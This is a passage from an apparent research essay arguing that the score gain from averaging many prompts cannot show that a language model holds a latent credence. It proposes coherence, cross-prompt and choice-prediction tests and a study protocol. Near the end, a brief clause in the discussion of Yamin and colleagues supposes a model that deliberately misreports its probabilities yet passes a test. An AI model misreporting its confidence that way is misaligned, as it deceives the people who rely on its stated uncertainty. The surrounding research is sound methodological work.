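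Averaging helps even a program that answers every question with a random number between 0 and 1. It lowers the program's expected Brier loss from 1/3 towards 1/4, and averaging ten draws gains 0.075. That is about eighteen times the 0.0042 that the AIA Forecaster gained from averaging ten runs, so the size of the gain does not measure credence.

Researchers can run a similar control on their own data by shuffling the answer key, so that forecasts about rainfall are scored against, say, election results. If the original forecasts were any good, the average member's loss will usually rise sharply. The loss of the mean forecast will rise by exactly the same amount, so the Brier gain will not change.

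Another control adds noise and then averages it away. Suppose a forecast of 0.7, from any source, is copied twice, with one copy raised by 0.2 and the other lowered by 0.2. The copies, 0.9 and 0.5, average back to 0.7, which scores 0.04 better than the copies do on average. All of that gain comes from removing the noise that was just added. Manski cites a 1950 paper by Hodges and Lehmann for the general result that, under a convex loss, picking one of several estimates at random does worse in expectation than using their mean.

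Noisy forecasts can average out to a stable underlying number even when that number is not a credence. Suppose a program counts the characters in a question, reads the last two digits of the count as a percentage, and adds a random error of up to 10 percentage points in either direction each time someone asks. For a question of 142 characters, its forecasts fall between 0.32 and 0.52, and their average approaches 0.42 as the errors cancel. Averaging recovers the number underlying every forecast, but that number depends only on the length of the question.

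Averages over different language models provide a more realistic control. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 208 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market. Ten were commercial cloud models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The other five, each from a different company, were small enough to run on a local machine. The table compares the average of the individual scores he reports with the score of the mean forecast.

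| Models | Average Brier loss | Loss of the mean forecast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.342 | 0.266 | 0.076 |
| Ten cloud models | 0.320 | 0.254 | 0.066 |
| Five local models | 0.388 | 0.345 | 0.043 |

Averaging can improve the score even of models that rank statements worse than chance. Each local model had an AUC-ROC below 0.5, so it gave a false statement a higher probability than a true one more often than not. Averaging their forecasts still gained 0.043, about ten times as much as the AIA Forecaster gained. Douven also tested all 15 models on 94 questions that resolved after their training data ended. The mean forecast had a loss of 0.313 on these questions, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5, and an AUC-ROC of 0.498, which is no better than chance. Its loss was still lower than the models' average loss, as the identity guarantees.

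*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,121 pairs of different models on questions from ForecastBench. The study divided 70 models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions, set aside the strongest model in each group, and paired the rest. The simple mean of a pair's forecasts scored at least as well as both members in 66% of the pairs, and at least as well as the group's strongest model in 6%. In every pair, it must have scored at least as well as the average of the two members' scores.

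Nobody concludes that a Llama model and a Claude model share a credence because averaging their predictions improves the score. The two may have learned from much of the same text, but a credence belongs to a single believer. Different prompts can query a single model, but researchers know that before they average the answers, so the gain from averaging is no further evidence that the model has a latent credence.

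### Fireflies and farmers

Yudkowsky made the same objection about human opinion in *The Error of Crowds*. He argued that Page's theorem is a tautology and holds for any numbers at all, including experts' weights in pounds treated as estimates of the price of oil in dollars. It therefore can't describe how opinions form, and the quantities in it need not correspond to any cause in the world. He was responding to the argument for modesty that people who can't show that they are better than average should adopt their group's view, because the group's average has a smaller error than its typical member.

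He then showed that a different loss reverses the advice. Suppose students estimate the answer to a maths problem, and each student's penalty is the square root of their error. If two students' estimates are too high by 1 and 9, their penalties are 1 and 3, an average of 2. The mean of their estimates is too high by 5, for a penalty of 2.24, so picking a student at random is better on average than using the mean. This is guaranteed only when the estimates err in the same direction, as probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event always do.

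Averaging the same forecasts, from the same model and prompts, improves the Brier score but worsens the score based on the square root of the error. If the improvement were evidence for a latent credence, the deterioration should be evidence against it, although nothing about the model has changed. The square root encourages forecasts of 0 or 1, which arguably makes it a bad score for probabilities, but the spherical score is strictly proper and can also favour a randomly chosen forecast over the mean.

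In the comments, a reader named Hal mentioned a contest in which 73 students guessed the number of beans in a jar and the average guess came third. He thought Jensen's inequality showed why averages do well in such problems. Yudkowsky disagreed. He replied that the surprising fact is that the guessers' errors nearly all cancel, leaving the group with almost no bias, and that Jensen's inequality doesn't explain this but "only takes advantage of it".

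Manski's 2010 paper on consensus choice applies the same inequality to practical decisions. In one example, farmers must decide in spring how intensively to plant, before they know the price of the crop. A farm that uses x units of input makes a profit of s·ln(x + 1) − x at a price of s, so a farmer who expects a price of p does best to use p − 1 units. Suppose two farmers expect prices of 2 and 8, so they use 1 and 7 units, and the price turns out to be 5. Their profits are 2.47 and 3.40, which average 2.93. If both had used the mean, 4 units, each would have made 4.05.

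The average improvement is 0.22 times the price, so it is positive at any price, but an individual farmer can still earn less than they would have alone. At a price of 20, the second farmer makes 28.2 with 4 units but would have made 34.6 alone. Manski therefore proposes that the farmers share the joint profit so that each receives at least what their own plan would have earned.

His result holds whatever people believe and however they decide, and he explicitly includes people with "no beliefs at all". In the example, both farmers would benefit from an arrangement based on the mean, but neither expects a price of 5, and only a farmer who expected that price would choose 4 units. The benefit is no reason to think that they share this expectation at some deeper level.

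Manski also applies the inequality to consensus forecasts in economics. He quotes a 1989 review by Robert Clemen, which reported "virtually unanimous" results that combining forecasts improves accuracy, and says that this regularity follows from Jensen's inequality. This is correct for the comparison he proves, between the loss of the mean forecast and the average loss of the individual forecasts. He also says more loosely that the mean is more accurate than the individual forecasts, which McNees's results show is false if it means every one of them. The inequality also doesn't explain the "dramatic" improvements that Clemen mentions, because it implies nothing about their size.

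The gain from averaging can impress people who don't know it is guaranteed. Manski cites 2006 experiments by Larrick and Soll in which most of the student participants did not understand that averaging has this advantage.

### What it means to attribute a credence

Keeling and Street defend three claims about researchers who attribute credences to language models, and the gain from averaging bears differently on each.

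Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean these attributions literally. They argue against two other readings. The first is that researchers use "credence" as shorthand for the probability of the next token, but researchers also attribute credences in propositions about films and history. The second is that researchers only want useful probabilities, whatever produces them, but many say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, which assumes that models have such confidence. On the literal reading, a model might lack a latent credence. If "credence" were only a name for the mean over prompts, any model that produced probabilities would have one, and no experiment would be needed to find it.

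Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. A credence here is a mental state that helps cause an agent's behaviour, together with the agent's preferences. The most promising argument they find is an inference to the best explanation. Some models can navigate a simulated environment through text commands and then describe its layout, and degrees of confidence about the environment might explain how. They think this inference is premature, because statistical patterns in language might explain the ability equally well.

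They give more weight to experiments in which a second, smaller network uses a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. That activity might still correspond to something other than belief, such as a desire that happens to correlate with truth, or to belief that doesn't come in degrees. All these arguments start from a result that needs explaining, whereas the arithmetic of averaging fully explains a gain over the average member.

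Their epistemic claim is that the usual methods may not detect credences even if models have them. For output probabilities, they look for a principle that would connect the numbers to a credence. The probability of "Yes" is not enough, because "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim. Dividing the total probability of affirmative words by the total for affirmative and negative words, much as researchers do with True and False, ignores answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which also indicate an attitude. It is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

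Rewording causes a further problem, because any such principle would arbitrarily favour one of several equivalent questions. In a footnote, Keeling and Street consider a variant of repeated sampling, similar to a prompt ensemble, that might solve this. They respond that it would need "independent theoretical motivation", meaning a reason to expect the result to reliably show signs of the credence. Scoring better than the average prompt cannot supply that reason, because averaging any set of differing numbers would produce the same kind of gain.

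### Is the averaged forecast accurate?

Someone who accepts the likelihood argument can still look for evidence in results that averaging does not guarantee. The most obvious is the averaged forecast's own score. For example, a prompt ensemble might have a Brier loss of 0.05 on a long list of difficult questions, which random numbers would almost never achieve.

Such a score is good evidence that the model's outputs contain information about the world, but many things contain information without having credences. You can forecast rain quite well from a table of how often it rains in each month. The closing prices on Manifold had a loss of 0.098 on Douven's 208 questions, far lower than any model's, partly because traders could keep updating until each question was settled. A closing price of 0.7 does not require any trader to have a credence of 0.7. Keeling and Street also quote Lin and colleagues'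 warning that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

High accuracy may also come from memorized answers. In Douven's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and 44% of those that resolved later. Averaging also usually adds little to the evidence that accuracy provides. If forecasts from single prompts have an average loss of 0.06 and their mean has a loss of 0.05, the single forecasts already provided nearly all the evidence that the model has relevant information.

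### Does it beat the best prompt?

Some ensembles beat their best prompt, as in 13 of the 14 cases in the study of safety classification, although convexity doesn't guarantee this. A shared credence could produce this result, but so could complementary biases. Suppose one almanac covers sport, another covers politics, and each gives a probability of 0.5 to anything outside its field. Their average can beat both almanacs over a mix of sporting and political questions because each contains information the other lacks.

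Different language models can complement one another in the same way. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined five models on 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. They used a version of the log score that gives 0 points to a forecast of 0.5 and 100 to a perfect forecast. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, and mixing them gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding a model fine-tuned for forecasting, whose forecasts were less similar, gained about 2.7 points.

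Aitchison and colleagues also tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. Leaving out Grok 4 made the best team's score about 1.7 points worse, a larger drop than leaving out any other member caused, although Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because they chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it and did not calculate confidence intervals.

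Averages of different models don't always beat the best one. Douven's mean of 15 models narrowly beat the best model on the 208 questions (0.266 against 0.273), but in *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, the mean of four models had a loss of 0.219, slightly worse than the best model's 0.217. A single run can also beat the average by chance, as Murphy notes about the five runs of his system.

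A forecast can beat the best member of an ensemble without using any information about the questions. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have beaten every one of Douven's models, on both the original 208 questions and the 94 later ones. On the later questions, a simple formula had a loss of 0.243, compared with 0.313 for the mean of all 15 models, and Douven attributes the improvement to complementary errors. The formula subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function, so its forecasts always fall between 0.27 and 0.73. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.25, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from avoiding extreme forecasts.

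Peng and colleagues tested for something similar. When they learned the weights from separate questions, the combination did at least as well as both members in 96% of pairs, and at least as well as the group's strongest model in 28%. These weights need not add up to 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. In one pair they were about 0.37 and 0.36, so two forecasts of 0.5 would combine to about 0.37. Learning the weights can therefore correct forecasts that are generally too high, as well as combine different information. As a control, Peng and colleagues adjusted each weaker model's probabilities separately, and concluded that such adjustments could not generally explain why pairs beat the strongest model.

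A win over the best prompt could still be modest evidence for a latent credence if such a win were more probable with a credence than without one. To show that, we would need to estimate how often prompts with complementary biases but no common credence produce the same win. The results for separate models suggest that this frequency is not close to zero.

### Why do the prompts have a stable centre?

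The Brier identity takes the forecasts as given, so it can't explain why a model's answers scatter around one value rather than another. If the average settles at 0.7 as a researcher adds more wordings of the question, it may seem that something in the model must be causing this.

Every distribution of numbers between 0 and 1 has a mean, and the average of many independent draws approaches it, whatever process produced them. The standard deviation of forecasts between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so the average of 100 independent forecasts typically lies within about 0.05 of the long-run mean. The average of many die rolls settles near 3.5 for the same reason.

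A model may never report the long-run average of its answers, just as a die never lands on its average of 3.5. Suppose half the wordings of a question yield 0.95 and the other half yield 0.05. The average is then 0.5, but no wording produces an answer near that. Saying that the model answers two different questions, or that it has no settled opinion, would be at least as natural as saying that it has a latent credence of 0.5.

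The centre also depends on which wordings the researcher chooses and how the researcher averages the answers. In the comments on *The Error of Crowds*, a reader named Robin pointed out that averaging estimates and then transforming the result usually gives a different answer from transforming them first. For example, averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds would usually give different results, even with enough wordings to make both averages stable, so they couldn't both be the model's credence.

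A tight cluster of answers would be stronger evidence of a latent credence than a stable mean, because not every distribution is tightly clustered. But we would still have to rule out other explanations. For example, a program that looks up the base rate for each type of question would give the same answer under every wording.

### Is a lack of evidence a reason for doubt?

None of this counts against a latent credence. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, whether they started at 3 to 7 or 9 to 1. A model could have a credence in every claim, and the mean over prompts could be an excellent estimate of it, even though the gain from averaging is no evidence of either.

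A missing result counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made that result more likely. A credence doesn't make the gain from averaging more likely, so learning that the gain was guaranteed is no reason to become less confident that a model has a credence, unless the gain had raised that confidence in the first place. Keeling and Street's view that credences are plausible is therefore unaffected, as are any reasons for it based on a model's abilities or internal activity. To change the odds, researchers need a test whose result is more likely, or less likely, with a credence than without one.

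## Tests that could show a latent credence

Researchers can test for a latent credence by checking whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability, whether its answers to one kind of prompt predict its answers to a very different kind, and whether its stated probabilities predict its choices. Averaging automatically improves some of these results too, so researchers have to subtract that improvement first.

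### Do the probabilities fit together?

If a model has a coherent credence of c in a claim, its credence in the negation is 1 − c. If its answers report both credences without bias, the long-run means of those answers add up to 1. Without a credence, the two means need not add up to 1, because each could depend on how its question is worded.

Averaging makes the fit look better in either case. In the i-th run, let pᵢ be the probability of the claim, qᵢ the probability of its negation, and vᵢ = pᵢ + qᵢ − 1 the violation. The averaged forecasts have a violation of v̄, the mean of the vᵢ, and the algebra behind the Brier identity gives

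v̄² = (1/k) · Σ vᵢ² − (1/k) · Σ (vᵢ − v̄)².

If the probabilities sum to 1.3 in one run and 1.1 in another, the squared violations are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. The averaged forecasts sum to 1.2, so their squared violation is 0.04. The absolute violation is also convex, so averaging can't raise it. Here it stays at 0.2, but it would fall if one sum were above 1 and the other below. The same reasoning applies to sets of alternatives where exactly one must come true, and to nested events. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the first event can't be more probable than the second.

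*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) measured these violations in a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the web. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote negations, sets of alternatives and nested events for 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The table gives the forecaster's squared violations for one run and for the mean of ten. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the runs are independent. The last two rows are for the program that answers with random numbers between 0 and 1.

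| Forecaster and rule | One run | Mean of ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, claim and negation | 0.0468 | 0.0112 | about 0.007 |
| GPT-5.1, sets of alternatives | 0.2237 | 0.1763 | about 0.171 |
| Random numbers, claim and negation | 0.1667 | 0.0167 | 0 |
| Random numbers, three alternatives | 0.5000 | 0.2750 | 0.2500 |

Averaging ten runs cut GPT-5.1's negation error by 76%. It would cut the random program's by 90%, so the reduction is not evidence of a latent credence. The error that would remain after unlimited runs is more informative, because it would be zero if the model had a coherent credence and reported it without bias. For negations, the remaining squared error is 0.007, which means that the long-run probabilities of a claim and its negation typically miss a sum of 1 by about 8 percentage points. For sets of alternatives, the sum typically misses by about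 41 points. In single runs, the Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. The two scores would be equal if the model always gave a negation one minus the probability of the claim.

A model with a coherent credence could still fail the test. Overstating both probabilities by about 4 points would be enough to produce the error of 0.007. The web searches may also return different articles for a question and its negation, so that the two probabilities rest on different evidence. Some of the pairs may also not be true opposites. Yuan and colleagues checked 50 by hand and found no mistakes, but up to about 6% of all the pairs could still be faulty. If 3% were faulty and their probabilities summed to 0.5 more or less than 1, those pairs alone would produce an error of 0.0075. Faulty questions are a much less likely explanation for the error on sets of alternatives,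 which is over twenty times as large.

Pulling reports towards 0.5 would break the sum rule for three alternatives but not the rule for a statement and its negation. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applies two theories of human judgment in which each answer comes from samples of an underlying probability. In one of them, the Bayesian Sampler, people combine the samples with a prior. If that prior is centred on 0.5, it pulls every report towards 0.5. If credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three alternatives each move a fifth of the way to 0.5, the reports are 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26, which sum to 1.10. But the negation of the second alternative moves from 0.7 to 0.66, so that pair still sums to 1. GPT-5.1's results have roughly this pattern. Yuan and colleagues found evidence against this explanation: pushing single forecasts away from 0.5 raised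 the combined violations by 28%, though it would also have amplified the noise in each run.

Passing the test doesn't establish a credence either. In the long run the random program gives 0.5 to everything, so it passes the negation test. It fails on sets of three alternatives, but a table of accurate base rates would pass both tests. People can also impose coherence. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile related forecasts, penalising violations during training. The model lowered the error on sets of alternatives to 0.022, far below what unlimited averaging could achieve. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set removes the violations. Coherence is therefore informative only if nobody has enforced the rule being tested.

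Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a harder rule, the law of total probability. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a gazette, may be careful or careless. The probability that the plant closes must equal

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307,

where 0.258 and 0.742 are the chances that the gazette is careful or careless, and the other two numbers are the chances of closure in each case. Potash asked seven models for every such probability in a separate call and compared the direct answer with the one implied by the parts. Asking some items in three wordings made it possible to estimate how much of the discrepancy would survive averaging.

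GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average discrepancy of 0.26 in log-odds, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM, with a 95% interval that included zero, and 0.28 for Gemini, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Four of the seven models had persistent discrepancies clearly above zero. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.00, but with only 83 comparisons the interval extended up to 0.14.

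The three wordings differed only in their opening words ("How likely is it that", for example), so a bias common to all three would also count as persistent. When the invented items stated every number, all seven models gave almost perfectly coherent answers, which may show only that they can do the arithmetic. Items that describe the evidence in words are a better test of whether a model has a latent credence.

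### Does one family of prompts predict another?

If different wordings elicit the same credence, a new wording should elicit it too. To test this, a researcher can divide the prompts into two families, A and B, average the probabilities within each family, and check whether A's means predict B's across questions.

The two families of prompts should be as different as possible, because near-duplicates would share their biases. *Pander Score* (2026) contains instructions for generating suitable prompts. Each prompt should read like a realistic request, and there should be a detectable difference between the answers of a model with a credence of 25% and one with a credence of 75%. The prompts must also differ in more than their wording. For the claim that a bridge will close next month, family A might ask for a percentage and family B for help with planning a commute. Turning the commuting advice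 into a number would then require a rule fixed in advance.

Any two reasonably accurate sources will agree to some extent because both reflect the facts. The researcher should therefore compare questions with the same outcome and a similar base rate, or control for outcome and base rate in a regression. If the model has a credence, the families should still agree about which events are more likely. In the equation pᵢ = c + eᵢ, suppose the errors in one family are independent of c and of the errors in the other family. Then the covariance between the family means equals the variance of c among comparable questions. If the families share only the outcome and the base rate, this covariance should be zero.

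The table shows four events with the same base rate, all of which happened, and two possible sets of answers from family B.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Correlation with A | Brier gain from averaging with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | | |
| Family B, related | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.00125 |
| Family B, unrelated | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.015 |

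The gain from averaging is twelve times as large when the families are unrelated, although only the related answers suggest a common source.

The guarantee for averaging also applies to this test. B's mean is a fixed target, just as an outcome is, so the squared distance of A's mean from it can't exceed the average squared distance of A's individual prompts. If averaging family A makes it better at predicting family B, that improvement is the Jensen gain again. A's ability to predict B at all, after accounting for the outcome and the base rate, is the informative result.

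Even that result could instead come from the training text. If the text mentions one candidate far more often than another, the model may favour that candidate in both families because the name is familiar, without having any degree of belief about the election. One control is to predict the model's answers to family B from a different model's answers to family A. If these predict as well as the model's own answers to family A, the agreement probably comes from text or evidence that both models share. If the model's own answers predict better, something specific to that model must link the families. This could be a credence or a bias towards certain names or phrases that appear in both sets of prompts.

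The researcher can narrow this down by changing the evidence. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* requires an estimate to stay the same when a prompt is paraphrased and to respond when its information changes. Its experiments included prompts with evidence removed and prompts with contradictory evidence. A number that depends on phrasing should fail the first requirement, and a memorised base rate should fail the second. The paper does not claim to reach a model's "true belief", and a procedure that calculates a probability from the supplied evidence could meet both requirements.

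A model that fails may still have a credence. It might give cautious travel advice whatever it expects to happen to the bridge, in which case family B measures caution instead. Before relying on a family, the researcher should check that the model's answers change when a prompt states the probability outright.

### Do the stated probabilities predict choices?

Keeling and Street's definition requires a credence to help cause behaviour, so it should affect what a model chooses as well as what it reports. Smolin and Wilder tested this with nine models and 500 cases in each of three settings. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which condition of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

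Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a point on a five-point scale. The other thirteen asked for a decision, and twelve of these set explicit terms. For example, a model might have to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%, consider a bet that would gain 4 points or lose 1, or treat a missed case as four times as costly as a false alarm. These three terms all set the threshold at 20%, so they call for the same choice.

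Smolin and Wilder then fitted one number between 0 and 1, z, to the responses on each case. In their model, the odds that the language model says yes are

(odds of z / odds of τ)^β,

where τ is the level of z at which yes and no are equally likely, and β, which must be positive, measures how sharply choices change around that level. With τ = 0.2 and β = 2, a z of 0.4 gives an 88% chance of yes, and a z of 0.1 gives a 16% chance. The restriction matters because a sufficiently flexible formula could encode any behaviour in a single number. Here a higher z must always make yes more likely.

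On new cases, they estimated z from the three probability reports alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the reports. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. The most capable models' predictions also remained accurate when a way of framing the decision, or a whole setting, was left out of the fitting. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference. A single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined, so a large ensemble of prompts would have added little.

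These results could have been different, and for some models they were. A model's reports would not predict its choices if the two had no common source, but the case description is itself a common source. Almost any sensible procedure will give an elderly patient with diabetes and high blood pressure a high probability and recommend screening. One doctor's reported probabilities could therefore predict the decisions of another doctor she has never met, without the two sharing a credence. As in the previous test, the control is that a model's reports should predict its own decisions better than another model's reports do.

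In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, then asked for probabilities and decisions after each piece of reasoning. The reported probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the case. The case description can't explain this difference because it didn't change, but the reasoning text can, because it was in the model's context for both answers.

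About half the variation in a model's probabilities for a single case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. If these probabilities express credences, each credence may belong to a particular run rather than to the model, and the average over fresh runs may not be any run's credence. Smolin and Wilder present belief as a useful way to predict behaviour, and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

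In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stated probability contains everything a model knows about the outcome. If it does, the model's choice of diagnosis should give no further information about what is true. They asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate contexts, using four medical datasets and four models or settings. The choice added information in all 16 combinations. Adding it to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by 16% on average for heart disease and by 2% for fever in children.

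Noisy reporting could cause this failure even if the model acts on a credence. Suppose it has a credence of 0.3 for one patient and 0.7 for another but reports 0.5 for both. Its choices will then reflect a difference that is missing from its reports. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on the value of z inferred from all 16 responses. For the most capable models, they found little information left over, although those responses included the decisions being checked.

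Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices shift consistently in one direction as the stated probability rises. The choices clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, and the other six were inconclusive. A model that passes both tests behaves like some roughly rational agent who holds the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues describe this as "closer to failing to falsify" the report than to proving it. A model that deliberately misreports could also pass. They also found that the models whose choices matched their reports weren't necessarily the ones with coherent probabilities. An agent can act on beliefs that break the rules of probability, so a study should report coherence separately from whether choices match reports.

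### A protocol for prompt-ensemble studies

A study that wants to draw a conclusion about credence from a prompt ensemble could proceed as follows.

1. Before collecting any answers, write down the questions, the prompts, the method of averaging and the results that would count against a credence. Use at least two unlike families of prompts, and set some questions aside for the final test.
2. Add negations, sets of three or more alternatives, and versions with changed evidence. Have people check that each is related to the original question as intended.
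3. Put every prompt to the model several times, each time in a fresh context. Disclose any step that makes the answers coherent, including training if it is known.
4. Report the Brier gain and the fall in squared violations, but do not count either as evidence.
5. Estimate the violation that would survive unlimited runs. With m independent runs, this is v̄² − s²/m, where s² is the variance of the violations calculated with m − 1. If ten runs have a mean violation of 0.1 and s² is 0.04, the estimate is 0.006. Average it over many questions, because individual estimates can be negative. Potash uses the same correction with m = 3, but in log-odds, where even unbiased reports can leave a discrepancy. Reports of 0.85 and 0.95 average 0.9, but their average log-odds correspond to about 0.91.
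6. On the questions set aside, test whether one family's means predict the other's after accounting for the outcome, the base rate and other models' answers to the same prompts.
7. Ask for choices at several stated odds, and test whether the model's own probabilities predict them better than another model's probabilities do.
8. Run the same analysis on random numbers and on a table of base rates. If either passes a test, passing that test is not evidence of a credence.
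9. State how probable each result would be with a credence and how probable it would be with shared training text or shared wording biases alone. If the two probabilities are about the same, report the accuracy of the ensemble and draw no conclusion about belief.
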